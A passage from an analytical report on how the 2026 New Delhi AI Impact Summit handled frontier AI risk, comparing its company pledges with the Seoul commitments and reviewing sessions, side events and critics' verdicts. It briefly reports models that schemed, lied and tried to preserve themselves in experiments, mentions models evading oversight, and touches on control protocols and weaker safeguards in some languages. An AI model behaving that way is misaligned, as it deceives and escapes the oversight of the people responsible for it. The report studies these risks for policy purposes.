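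Under the language pledge, companies will evaluate their systems in "a subset of languages and cultural contexts" and work with local organisations on tests for languages that developers have neglected. The pledge has no deadline, and companies can choose the languages, the tests and the AI systems, so a company could keep it with a thorough programme in 30 languages or a small one in two.

According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), India's IT ministry wanted evidence about jobs, skills and productivity so that governments could increase the benefits of AI while reducing the risks of "technological change". It also wanted language tests so that AI would work well for a diverse population. Both aims are useful for a country with India's workforce and 22 official languages, but neither has much to do with catastrophic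 risk.

The fullest list of signatories is in *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* (2026), by the consultancy The Asia Group. It names seven international companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four Indian ones (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket). TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists the same companies except Amazon and Cohere.

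Balaraman Ravindran told Singh in June that the process was "unfortunately sidetracked when two companies declined to sign". He did not name them or give their reasons, and no public account appears to do so. Amazon and Cohere are missing from TelecomLive's shorter list, but this is not good evidence that they refused, because TelecomLive only describes the companies that the pact "includes". Gusain (2026) reported in Firstpost that Elon Musk's company xAI was absent from the summit, but its absence does not show that it refused to sign.

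The refusals are odd because the commitments were so undemanding. Ravindran said in the same conversation with Singh that the organisers had kept them "lightweight" in what they required companies to guarantee. Usage data is commercially sensitive because it shows competitors where a product is succeeding, and this may explain some of the refusals. Whatever the reason, the refusals suggest that India would have had trouble getting the same companies to accept anything as demanding as limits on dangerous models.

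### Compared with the Seoul commitments

Companies had accepted such limits in principle less than two years earlier, in the Seoul commitments. The UK government published the text of those commitments, which is mainly about severe risks and overlaps only slightly with the New Delhi text.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Companies define the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable without safeguards | Nothing |
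| Testing | They assess risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training | They test how well systems work in some languages and cultures |
| Security of model weights | They protect unreleased weights against outside attackers and dishonest staff | Nothing |
| Risks that they cannot mitigate | They do not develop or deploy the model if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds | Nothing |
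| Publication | They publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | They publish usage statistics by the Geneva summit |
| Sensitive information | They share details that are unsafe to publish with trusted bodies, including their home governments | Nothing |

The companies' promise not to develop or deploy a model is the most important entry. It applies to severe misuse, where a company finds that its model could help a novice make a pathogen and that users can easily get around the safeguards. It also applies to a model that evades oversight in tests.

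The Seoul text has serious weaknesses, however. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its model has crossed them, so a company under commercial pressure could choose a generous threshold or an easy test. Companies face no penalty for breaking the promise, and they can withhold commercially sensitive information, which makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether they have broken it. But a journalist or a regulator can at least ask a company where its threshold is and what it did when a model came close, while the New Delhi text provides no basis for comparable questions.

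All seven international companies on the Asia Group's list had also signed in Seoul, so in principle their promises there still applied alongside the new ones made in New Delhi. The four Indian companies had not signed in Seoul and joined only the pledges on data and languages.

Sarvam's largest new model, which has 105 billion parameters and works in 22 Indian languages, would probably not count as frontier AI under the Seoul definition. So "Frontier" in the title of the New Delhi pledges describes most of the signatories but not all, and it does not describe the subject of the pledges.

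### What became of the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments had some effect. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, records the original 16 signatories, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute put the number at 20 after the Paris summit. According to the Safety Report, 12 companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Not every signatory would have needed an update that year, but the gap suggests some had done little.

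The better frameworks influenced companies' decisions. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic added safeguards to new models without proof that the models were dangerous, following their own rules about what to do near a threshold. California also passed an act that year requiring the largest developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, which is close to what they had voluntarily promised in Seoul.

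Companies interpreted the Seoul commitments very differently. At the Paris summit, Sara Hooker, then head of research at Cohere, said the company's response had concentrated on privacy, security, data and "multilingual impact". MLex reported that she contrasted this with other companies' interest in "maybe more sci fi, long-term risks". She also doubted how useful voluntary commitments would be in the long term. Cohere's focus was reasonable for a company that sells AI to businesses, but it meant that its document was largely about subjects other than the severe risks the commitments were meant to address. Languages became a central theme of the New Delhi summit a year later.

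There is no sign that anyone at the summit reviewed the Seoul commitments. Perrigo found that the new commitments made "no overt mention" of earlier summits' efforts on AI risk. *From Safety to Impact* (Ranjan, Bhandari and Bhatt, 2026) describes corporate commitments as part of the structure built in Seoul and says the organising frame had "shifted decisively" by New Delhi.

A review would not have required new promises or a consensus of 90 governments. The organisers could have published a table of the 20 signatories showing who had a safety framework, when they had last revised it and whether it covered the security of model weights. Several of the companies' leaders were at the summit and could have answered questions about the gaps. Some would have disliked the comparison, and India might have lost signatures on its own pledges. But if summit organisers collect promises and never check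 them, companies have little reason to keep the difficult ones.

### Whether usage data and language tests serve safety

Ravindran thinks the New Delhi commitments contribute to safety. He told Singh that without measurement nobody can know which problems deserve attention. His main example was jobs, which he counts as a safety issue. He said AI is spreading faster in some countries and industries than in others, and officials need to know where before they make policy.

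The argument also partly applies to catastrophic risk. The Safety Report noted that companies hold most of the evidence about misuse, and under the pledge they would share some of what they see. Usage statistics could also show how much work people hand over to AI agents without checking it. An agent needs unsupervised access to cause a loss of control, so a government would want to know if banks or power companies were granting it.

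But statistics of this kind are badly suited to finding severe misuse. Suppose a company studies a million conversations and 20 of them, or 0.002%, are serious attempts to get help with a pathogen. In a published table, that share would round to zero, or the company would merge it into a larger category to protect users' privacy. The company could do everything it promised and publish accurate data on programming, homework and marketing, and readers would still learn nothing about those 20 conversations.

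Developers find cases of severe misuse by investigating suspicious accounts. In November 2025, one developer disclosed a largely automated intrusion that it had found this way. The New Delhi text covers only economic uses, so a company can leave out criminal ones. A pledge to share the results of these investigations with governments and other companies would have done more about severe misuse. It would have needed little new research, because several companies already occasionally publish misuse reports.

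Language tests are more directly relevant to misuse because, as the Network's members had noted, safeguards may be weaker in some languages. A company could check this by translating a few hundred requests that its model should refuse and comparing the refusal rates. If the model refused 98% of them in English and 70% in Bengali, the company would know to improve its safeguards in Bengali.

The pledge does not require that test. It refers to multilingual "capabilities" and to high-quality experiences for users, so the natural way to keep it is to measure whether a model gives good answers, for example about crops or contracts. Good answers in Bengali do not show whether the safeguards work in Bengali, and a model that becomes more capable in a language may also become more useful to attackers who speak it. Companies would need to test helpfulness and refusals together, which the pledge allows.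 Neither kind of language test helps much with loss of control, since an agent's tendency to evade oversight has no obvious connection with the language of its instructions.

### Delivery since February

By early December 2026 the companies did not appear to have published any joint account of their progress, but they are not late, because the only deadline is the Geneva summit. In June, four months after the signing, Ravindran set a fairly low expectation, saying that "regardless of how the follow-up happens", the companies had at least made a headline commitment to think about the Global South.

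It will also be hard to tell what the pledges have changed. Before the summit, Anthropic was already publishing statistics on how its models affect jobs, as Amodei said in his keynote, and had arranged its work on Indian languages, so it can deliver much of what it promised by continuing. The same pledge would be a real change for a company that had never released usage data. A fair assessment in Geneva would therefore have to compare what each company publishes with what it was publishing in early 2026.

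The Asia Group expected companies to report through existing channels such as the one from the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* lets organisations submit reports at any time and publishes them online. Its next analysis will draw on reports received by 1 September 2026 and should give some indication of which organisations have done what.

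This channel's questions also cover how a company identifies and manages risks, so a company that used it to report on language tests would have to think about risk management too. But Brookings found that the format makes reports difficult to compare and that the process needs stronger checks on whether the information is true. Outsiders have the same difficulties with the Seoul frameworks.

### From New Delhi to limits on capability

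Company leaders became much more explicit about the dangers over the rest of the year. In June, Hassabis told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading AI companies, and he called for "smart regulation" that could keep up with the technology. In New Delhi he had asked for guardrails without saying who should require them. By June he was describing why companies might not build them on their own, since each fears losing ground to the others.

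On 30 November, Amodei announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused releases of new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

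These measures concern the same two risks he named in one sentence in February, and they specify a company, a task and in some cases a date. Withholding models until the filters are better is very close to what companies promised in Seoul. The delay in training is modest. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A pause by one company does little to slow the others, though it may make it easier for them to pause too.

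On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. In New Delhi, Altman had presented superintelligence as something society should prepare for, and the only measure he proposed on this scale was an international body with unspecified powers.

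The proposal resembles the thresholds that companies promised in Seoul to set, but those were for severe risks, such as help with a biological weapon. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring general ability through perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, which falls to 10 if the probability rises to 1 in 10. Formally, perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities.

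Unlike many tests of dangerous abilities, this approach doesn't depend on a model's cooperation, because perplexity is calculated directly from the probabilities the model assigns to a text. It would also give companies a single number to negotiate over. But perplexity doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. A specialised biological model could stay well under the limit because it predicts ordinary prose poorly, and still help someone design a pathogen.

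Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. This can make an agent much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while building the sort of autonomous system Amodei had warned about in New Delhi.

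## What was discussed in the sessions and side events

Besides speeches by leaders and executives, the six-day event included hundreds of panels, workshops and round tables. Panel organisers did not need 90 governments to agree on their subjects, so frontier risks could have featured prominently in these sessions even though the Delhi Declaration left them out.

### Counting the sessions

The official agenda pages name too few individual sessions to show how many concerned loss of control, severe misuse or the safety of frontier models. IndiaAI's *Agenda* (2026), which is marked as tentative, has one paragraph for each day. For 18 February, it lists the research symposium and a few other events, then groups all the remaining talks at three venues under "Keynotes / Panel Discussions / Roundtables".

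The total number of sessions is uncertain. *The Biggest AI Summit Yet*, by Fathom, which attended the summit, gives 400 official sessions, while The Pioneer's *AI summit showcases inclusive vision* (2026) gives more than 500 sessions and 3,250 speakers. Just before the summit opened, Apar Gupta, the founder of an Indian digital rights group, analysed 793 public events in The Wire's *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026). These sources probably counted different things, since a workshop elsewhere in the city could be a public event without being an official session.

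Gupta found that government bodies helped organise about 40% of the events, and that multinational companies and industry associations accounted for another 35%. That left about a quarter for everyone else, including most of the researchers and campaigners who might have proposed a session on catastrophic risk. In his rough keyword analysis, words like "innovation", "growth" and "scale" were very common, while "bias" and "accountability" were mostly missing from the titles of high-level plenaries. He gives no figure for "safety" or "risk".

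The most detailed breakdown is in Nanobits' *IndiaAI Impact Summit* (2026), a newsletter whose author used AI tools to sort 529 livestreamed sessions from four days into 14 categories. The largest were society and social good (124 sessions), governance and policy (92), and education and skills (57). Governance made up 17% of the sessions but only about 10% of the 875,000 views. The author thought biosecurity got too little attention in the governance sessions, given that more than 1,500 AI tools for biological design already exist. This fits with the leaders' silence on biological weapons. But the author did not watch every session, and an AI summary of more than 90 videos could easily miss a short exchange about pathogens.

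Daily bulletins give a similar impression. *THE TALK* (2026), from the Indian consumer policy organisation CUTS, lists the second day's main subjects as competitiveness, ethical public systems, governance in practice, workforce readiness, cybersecurity, health care and creativity. On the first day, CUTS reported that speakers at a policymakers' dialogue emphasised India's preference for light regulation.

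In these reports and the published transcripts, two sessions at the main summit clearly meet the counting rule, both held on 20 February: the panel where Yoshua Bengio discussed the Safety Report, and a ministerial panel on international coordination of AI safety. Three others partly meet it. The first is the research symposium session where Bengio also spoke. The second was on American standards for AI agents, and according to Digital Watch, speakers there discussed the security measures developers would need before they could safely give agents access to sensitive data. Digital Watch's *Building Trustworthy AI Foundations and Practical Pathways* covers the third, on a database of AI risks in India, where one speaker discussed alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

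Five is a minimum, because many sessions left no detailed written record. Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Canadian think tank CIGI said during the summit that the world is least ready for artificial general intelligence and superintelligence (Republic World, 2026). Other speakers probably made similar remarks that no reporter wrote down.

### The estimate of 60 percent

Balaraman Ravindran had a very different impression. In their June podcast, he and Singh discussed why the press had described the summit as neglecting safety. Ravindran said that "more than 60 percent, I would say" of the events and discussions had focused on "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". The episode's written notes list safety, trust and cross-border collaboration instead. Leaving out "access" makes the figure sound much more like a claim about safety than it was in the conversation.

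Ravindran did not explain how he arrived at the number, which seems to have been an informal estimate. He grouped these subjects together because they all contribute to developing and using AI safely. That is loosely true, but almost any responsible use of AI would fit that description.

Ten hand-picked sessions show how much the percentages depend on the choice of category, though they can't be used to estimate percentages for the whole summit. Most of the session titles come from Nanobits and The Pioneer. NeGD's *Trust, Safety and Governance Take Centre Stage at Agentic AI Roundtable* (2026), from the Indian government's e-governance division, describes the round table on agents as a discussion of safety, accountability, cybersecurity and public trust. The session on workplaces, recorded in Digital Watch's *AI for Safer Workplaces & Smarter Industries Transforming Risk into Real-Time Intelligence*,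 was partly about software that helps companies prevent accidents.

| Session | Frontier risk | Any harm from AI | Safety, access or cross-border work |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Coordination | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agentic AI round table | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI and Children: Turning Safety Principles into Practice | No | Yes | Yes |
| Towards a Safer South | No | Yes | Yes |
| The Public Service AI Stack | No | No | Yes |
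| Nepal Engagement Session | No | No | Yes |
| AI for Safer Workplaces | No | No | No |
| AI and the Future of Skilling | No | No | No |
| AI Is Your New Teammate | No | No | No |
| India's Intelligence Infrastructure for Sovereign AI | No | No | No |
| **Share of the ten** | **10%** | **40%** | **60%** |

The share of the programme about "safety" is therefore 10%, 40% or 60%, depending on the definition. Some of the classifications are also debatable. For example, panellists at the session on public services wanted AI to be accountable and transparent, so that session could reasonably move into the middle column, which would raise the column's share to 50%.

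Searching the titles for "safe", "safer" or "safety" also gives 40%, but partly by luck, because it counts the session on workplace accidents and misses the round table on agents. Other technical words have the same problem. Global Network Initiative's *MAP AI February 17 Agenda* (2026) lists a closing panel on "Global Cooperation and Alignment on AI Governance", where "alignment" appears to mean agreement between governments.

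Ravindran's estimate is plausible for the category he described. The newsletter's governance and social-good categories make up 41% of its sessions, and sessions in other categories about access to health care or education could bring the total past 60%. Globethics' *Landmark Global South Summit calls for democratic AI governance* (2026) also calls trust and safety one of the most widely discussed themes, though Globethics itself ran a round table on that subject.

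Two of the 529 livestreamed sessions were clearly about frontier risk. Even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be 20, or less than 4% of the sessions, whereas 60% would be about 317.

### AI Safety Connect's day at the Imperial

The longest discussions of frontier risk took place on 18 February at the Imperial hotel, where AI Safety Connect held its main event with the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a scientific society directed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. About 250 invited guests attended, according to Lokmat Times' *AI Safety Connect convenes 250 global leaders in New Delhi* (2026), and the programme had nine panels as well as workshops and demonstrations. Cyrus Hodes, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, complained that "the word safety keeps missing from the title" of such meetings and said the aim was to put it back.

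Bengio held a public conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Bengio said AI systems would be able to do most of the intellectual tasks that people can do "in a matter of years, not decades". Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis made similar forecasts from the main stage the next day, so they disagreed with Bengio less about how soon such systems would arrive than about how much attention to give the danger.

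Dick Schoof, the Dutch prime minister, also spoke at the event. He argued that middle powers, countries with less influence over AI than the United States or China, are not "powerless spectators" because together they make up most of the world economy, and he asked them to cooperate on shared standards. His appearance gave AI safety more prominence, but he does not name a particular danger in Lokmat Times' account.

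Some of the day was about the summit's wider subjects rather than frontier safety. Amitabh Kant, India's former chief G20 negotiator, said AI would not be "fit for purpose" if women, farmers and students did not use it. The programme also included demonstrations of child-safety tools. Voice&Data reported that Nicolas Miailhe, the other founder, gave equal weight at a briefing that week to immediate harms, such as misinformation and lost jobs, and to the race towards superintelligence.

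Russell gave the most technical talk. Two attendees who later published an account of the week say he discussed inverse reinforcement learning and control protocols with Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR AI. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system works out what people want by observing what they do, instead of pursuing a goal written by a programmer. This could help with misalignment because a fixed goal is likely to leave something out. But people often act against their own interests, so a system that learns from their behaviour can still misjudge what they want. Control protocols are precautions, such as monitoring the system's actions, that are meant to work even if its goals are bad.

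At another session, SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, presented what AI Safety Connect (2026) described as quantitative risk modelling. The two attendees report that it covered cyberattacks and gave policymakers concrete measures. As a simplified illustration with made-up numbers, suppose criminals attempt 100 attacks a year on a country's hospitals, 5% succeed and each success costs $2 million. The expected annual loss is $10 million. If AI lets them attempt 150 attacks and raises their success rate to 8%, the expected number of successes rises to 12 and the expected loss to $24 million.

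An official can use this to see which factors contribute most to the danger. For instance, holding the success rate at 5% would cut the loss to $15 million, while holding attempts at 100 would cut it only to $16 million. The method is one way to build the kind of risk model that the Network's members had debated in San Diego. It works best for crimes with a long record. For a kind of biological attack that has never happened, experts would have to guess most of the numbers.

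### Red lines and requests to industry

According to AI Safety Connect, the 18 February workshop "Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks" built on the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international appeal for limits that no AI system or user should be allowed to cross.

A useful red line has to be specific enough to check. "People must stay in control of AI" would be hard to enforce, because a company and a regulator could disagree for years about whether people had lost control. An evaluator could test for violations of a narrower rule, such as "No AI system may copy itself to another computer without permission." The two attendees were disappointed on this point. They say nearly everyone in the room agreed, the proposed limits were minimal (AI must not cause deaths or produce images of child sexual abuse), and nobody explained how to enforce them.

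Red lines are meant to be a minimum, and governments are more likely to accept a short list of limits that nobody would defend breaking, so the complaint that the limits are low is only partly fair. The lack of enforcement is the more serious problem, because without checks, even a red line that everyone accepts is not much different from the general promises in the summit's official texts.

Panels that day also included people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Amazon Web Services and the Frontier Model Forum. AI Safety Connect and the consultancy DGA Group ran a further event for industry on 19 February. AI Safety Connect's invitation, *Shared Responsibility*, argued that frontier companies and the largest cloud providers hold most of the resources, so their practices increasingly determine what safe AI means for everyone else. The two attendees heard speakers discuss how awkward it is for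 American policy that Washington restricts technology exports to China while advocates of AI safety want China's cooperation.

LatestLY reported that the founders ended by asking companies to develop a shared language about safety, let governments help write standards instead of just receiving them, and bring "a commitment, a pilot, or a metric" to the next meeting. These were modest requests, although a company that brought a metric for severe misuse would have gone beyond anything in the New Delhi commitments. The organisers also held closed-door talks with senior people from industry and promised to publish the results.

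### The ministerial panel

AI Safety Connect's panel at Bharat Mandapam on 20 February was the clearest example of an official session about frontier risk. The hall had 200 seats, according to AI Safety Connect's *International AI Safety Coordination*, and the speakers included two ministers, the head of the OECD and a vice-president of the World Bank. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) has a machine-generated transcript of the panel.

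Russell introduced the session and said countries had to coordinate because harms such as "loss of human control altogether" cross borders. Tallinn worried less about how people use AI than about what happens inside the leading companies, which he said were in a "cutthroat race" to build superintelligence. He said none of them could slow down alone, and that the US government was reluctant to interfere because it relies on AI for economic strength. He wanted a slowdown, and more openness so that the public would know what the companies' leaders know.

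The moderator, the former American diplomat Eileen Donahoe, asked Tallinn how a ban on superintelligence would work. The Future of Life Institute had called for one in an October 2025 statement, to last until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be developed safely and strong public support for doing so. Tallinn said the statement had more than 130,000 signatures and spoke mostly about political pressure. His one practical argument was that the high cost of frontier AI makes it easier to govern, because nobody can run an illegal $10 billion project.

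He is right that a project of that size is hard to hide. But the argument depends on the cost staying high and on every country that could host such a project making it illegal, and Tallinn had just explained why the most important of those countries probably would not ban it.

Officials mostly talked about practical safety measures rather than superintelligence. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, agreed that "occasionally we should slow down" to test and audit systems, but his aim was to build trust in AI so that people would use it. His priority was a shared system for reporting incidents and near misses, which might one day become an international response centre. Companies that reported problems in good faith would not be penalised. Such a system could be valuable for loss of control, where near misses may be the only chance to learn. He said 25 organisations in nine countries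 had already reported on how they manage risks under the G7's Hiroshima process.

Josephine Teo explained why turning science into policy takes so long. When Singapore expanded its airport, officials had to decide how long an aircraft should wait to take off after an A380, a very large jet that disturbs the air behind it. They needed research, then tests and simulations, including for tropical storms. Airlines would also have trouble if every country set a different rule. She wanted better AI testing tools within a year, along with an updated list of research priorities.

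Aviation is an encouraging comparison, but air traffic officials know what they are trying to prevent and can measure it, both of which are harder with frontier AI.

Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, began with scams, deepfakes and risks to children and older people. He argued that standards and laws have little effect without an agency to enforce them, and wanted Southeast Asian countries to build such agencies through their new AI safety network. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank said developing countries would have to learn from the companies and governments that already test systems by attacking them.

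In the transcript, only a professor and an investor spoke explicitly about losing control of AI. None of the four officials disputed the danger, and several of their proposals would help with it, but they justified those proposals by citing trust, fraud and cyberattacks. Like Bengio's panel that morning, the session came too late to influence the leaders' speeches.

### A research network for the Global South

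Another session on 20 February launched a network of research institutes and civil society groups, mostly from the Global South. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) uses "AI Safety" in the title but calls it the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI in the text. Ravindran, who helped set up the network, also uses "trustworthy". He described it as an unofficial product of the summit, with the IndiaAI Mission's blessing but no government backing.

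Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research organisation Digital Futures Lab, opened the launch by explaining the members' concern that governments and companies in the Global South are quickly introducing AI into critical services, often where institutions are weak and inequality is deep. On this view, safety depends heavily on where people use a system. The same medical chatbot may be fairly safe in a city hospital where a doctor checks its answers, but dangerous in a village clinic with no doctor.

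The Indian risk database, ASTRA, follows similar reasoning. Nanobits says it is meant to correct the "contextual blindness" of international lists of AI risks, which tend to overlook caste bias and poor internet connections. Evaluators in rich countries could easily miss such problems, and the people affected have little say over how companies design the models.

This work covers severe misuse and loss of control only indirectly. Local researchers may be the first to notice if an AI agent behaves strangely in a power company or a government office, and they would need contacts abroad to warn others. But a list of risks that starts from today's public services won't help them work out which abilities to look for in next year's models. Coordination could also be a problem. Ravindran raised the subject at the launch because several AI safety networks already existed.

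### Two attendees' account of the week

The two attendees' account is useful because they went to the main summit and AI Safety Connect's event, and criticised both. They are part of India's AI safety community and describe themselves as newcomers to policy.

They praised the main summit for being free and open to nearly anyone, and they learned what officials, teachers and charities cared about: job losses, biased systems and who owns computing power. The sessions they attended were mostly vague. Nobody discussed people gradually losing influence to AI systems or the concentration of economic power, and speakers often avoided the audience's questions. A panel on education debated whether a school principal should decide how much time children spend with AI. The two thought this debate missed how much AI would change what schools are for.

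They also say that some panellists were much more open in private about serious risks and their own uncertainty. If this was common, the public sessions and a count of their titles would both understate how worried the participants were. The two did not know whether speakers were following a wish from above to present AI positively or did not realise how fast it was advancing, and each explanation could be true of different people. They name no one and quote no private remarks, so nobody else can check how large the gap was.

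They found AI Safety Connect's event better organised and more focused, and could walk up to well-known researchers after a talk. But they thought it was aimed too much at policymakers. Many of the people they questioned there could not name an evaluation or report that informed their views on risk, and some seemed to repeat that safety was important without having thought about what it would require. They were also unhappy with how little anyone said about the concentration of power.

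The two attendees saw only a small fraction of the several hundred sessions, and they chose mainly those on governance and policy. They believe AI is advancing very quickly, so they may have been too harsh on sessions about other topics, such as classroom software, for leaving out superintelligence. Their account is good evidence of what happened in the sessions they attended but weak evidence about the rest. Their criticism of the safety event deserves some extra weight because they were sympathetic to its cause.

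On 17 February they held and paid for their own AI safety gathering. About 80 people registered and 30 to 40 came. At separate tables, attendees discussed threats, future abilities and whether to pause AI development. A messaging group for the AI safety community at the summit grew to about 180 members, which was small for an event with hundreds of thousands of visitors but more than the gathering's organisers had expected.

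They said they had arranged it informally because safety was not a formal track at the summit. IndiaAI lists Safe and Trusted AI as an official theme, but the working group on that theme negotiated documents, mostly before the summit, so visitors could not follow its work from session to session. The two attendees also found no practical way to filter the timetable by subject.

NeGD's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* (2026), a government account, does call the ministerial panel the closing dialogue of an "International AI Safety Coordination track". This was probably AI Safety Connect's series, which had begun at the Imperial two days earlier and ended with that panel. Safety was an official theme for governments, but a visitor who wanted to spend the week learning about frontier risk had to piece together a few scattered sessions and, if invited,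 the events outside.

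## How safety researchers, organisers and other critics judged the summit

Some of the best-known criticism of the summit consists of forecasts that writers made before the leaders spoke, based on the agenda and interviews with the organisers. Other writers judged the summit between late February and June, when they could compare the plans with the results.

### Forecasts and verdicts

In January, the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, published *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026). It warned that "democratization", the summit's theme, could come to mean only "access", with more people using the products of a few large companies but nobody gaining any power over those companies. A week before the opening, Transformer expected little progress on AI governance and perhaps a slight improvement on the Paris summit.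 *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published by the British think tank Chatham House on 18 February, predicted that such a crowded platform would not produce a meaningful international agreement.

These forecasts were mostly right, but that is weak support for the reasoning behind them. Chatham House blamed overcrowding and Transformer blamed a lack of focus, but someone who expected only that the US would refuse any text about risk would have predicted much the same declaration.

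Verdicts after the summit were more varied. Fathom, an American non-profit that works on AI governance, wrote a week later that India had traded ambition on governance for broad access and optimism. Its staff saw some successes but left with concerns about the state of the global conversation. In March, Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), written by people who attended, described the event as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". It judged that safety had survived as a practical problem of testing and standards, and recommended starting with tests of how reliably models perform on known abilities. Such tests are easier than looking for unknown abilities, but they would not reveal a new ability to help an attacker.

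Carnegie India gave the most favourable verdict from outside the government. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection published in April, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) wrote that the discussion had matured from existential threats to making AI trustworthy and secure. They noted that the declaration leaves out "safety", but argued that India had broadened the subject to include security. That claim is doubtful, because governments at Bletchley had already named cybersecurity and biotechnology as their main concerns. Carnegie India was also judging a summit it had helped to prepare, as a "knowledge partner" of the working group on economic growth and social good.

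### What the Future of Life Institute asked for

The Future of Life Institute published the most detailed requests of any safety group. It released them on 15 February, the day before the summit opened, which left little time to influence texts that officials had been negotiating for months. The institute may have made some of the same requests privately before then. Its *Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit* (2026) contains about 15 proposals, and the table compares the ones closest to frontier risk with what is publicly known about the results.

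| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Countries, including those of the Global South, jointly evaluate extreme-risk abilities | The summit's published agreements contain no such arrangement |
| Senior officials receive a closed-door briefing on the largely automated cyberattack of November 2025 | Unknown; a closed briefing might leave no public record |
| Governments commit to respond to large-scale risks, including loss of control and help with weapons | The declaration mentions neither |
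| A new Global South network helps countries build their own capacity to evaluate advanced AI | Researchers launched the network, but it is mainly concerned with AI in local services |
| Countries support safety evaluation in more languages | Companies promised to test how well their systems work in more languages, but not whether safeguards hold |
| Governments hold summits more often | The next summit is 16 months after New Delhi |

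The institute also expected an action plan for a "CERN for AI", a publicly funded research centre that many governments would run together, like the particle-physics laboratory in Geneva. It wanted researchers to build capacity for safety evaluation before they received computing power and models. There is no sign that governments agreed on a plan. In April, Singh and colleagues were still suggesting that Switzerland could start talks on whether to create such a body.

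The Future of Life Institute considered even annual summits too infrequent, but governments have been spacing them further apart. The gap was under seven months between Bletchley and Seoul, about nine months between Seoul and Paris, and twelve between Paris and New Delhi. It will be sixteen months between New Delhi and Geneva. If the length of task that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every seven months, as it had been when the Safety Report came out, it will grow almost fivefold in that time.

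The requests that fitted India's own plans, such as the research network and work on languages, came closest to success. The institute had tried to make the others fit too. It told the Indian government that safety and strategic autonomy are inseparable, since someone could use AI to make a biological weapon and a country that cannot test foreign models has to trust other people's assessments. It also suggested that India and other emerging economies use their combined market power to demand testing for catastrophic risk before companies release a model. The organisers therefore had a safety argument designed for a developing country, but little time to act on it.

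### Whether the broad agenda weakened the summit

Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect told Transformer before the summit that he was "a bit worried" the wider agenda would dilute what governments had started at Bletchley. He said a good consultant would tell an organiser with seven working groups to push one thing or maybe two. Transformer added that the small groups at Bletchley and Seoul had produced concrete commitments, while the United Nations and others were already dealing with the broader subjects. When its reporter suggested to Abhishek Singh that the summit lacked focus, he said he didn't know why people would say that and called the agenda "quite wide and comprehensive".

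The comparison between small and large summits is suggestive, but there have been only four summits, and other things changed besides their size. A new American government took office three weeks before the Paris summit and opposed much of what its predecessor had signed.

The seven themes did not force anyone to leave out catastrophic risk. The declaration has a separate three-sentence section on security and trust, which could have mentioned biological weapons. The broad agenda probably did more to draw attention away from catastrophic risk than to keep it out of the declaration. A minister could spend two days in New Delhi in meetings about farming, data centres and skills without meeting anyone who tests models for dangerous abilities.

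Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who attended all four summits and is president of the Carnegie Endowment, Carnegie India's parent organisation, defended the broader approach. In the April podcast *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026), he argued that a global conversation about risk is impossible without also taking seriously what people stand to gain. He gave the example of fossil fuels, saying that people who were already comfortable saw little need for them, while others gained cheaper food and transport but often lived closest to the pollution.

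This is a good reason to put benefits on the agenda, but it does not explain why the risks had to be dropped from the main text. Cuéllar himself seems far from reassured about them. When asked which danger people underrate, he chose loss of control and cited models that had schemed, lied and tried to preserve themselves in controlled experiments. He also said governments still could not be confident that, before release, developers test every model that might help people create biological, chemical or cyber weapons. He does not want development to slow down, but given these concerns, his case for the broad summit is compatible with the complaint that it achieved too little on frontier risk.

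### Whether the absence of a catastrophe is reassuring

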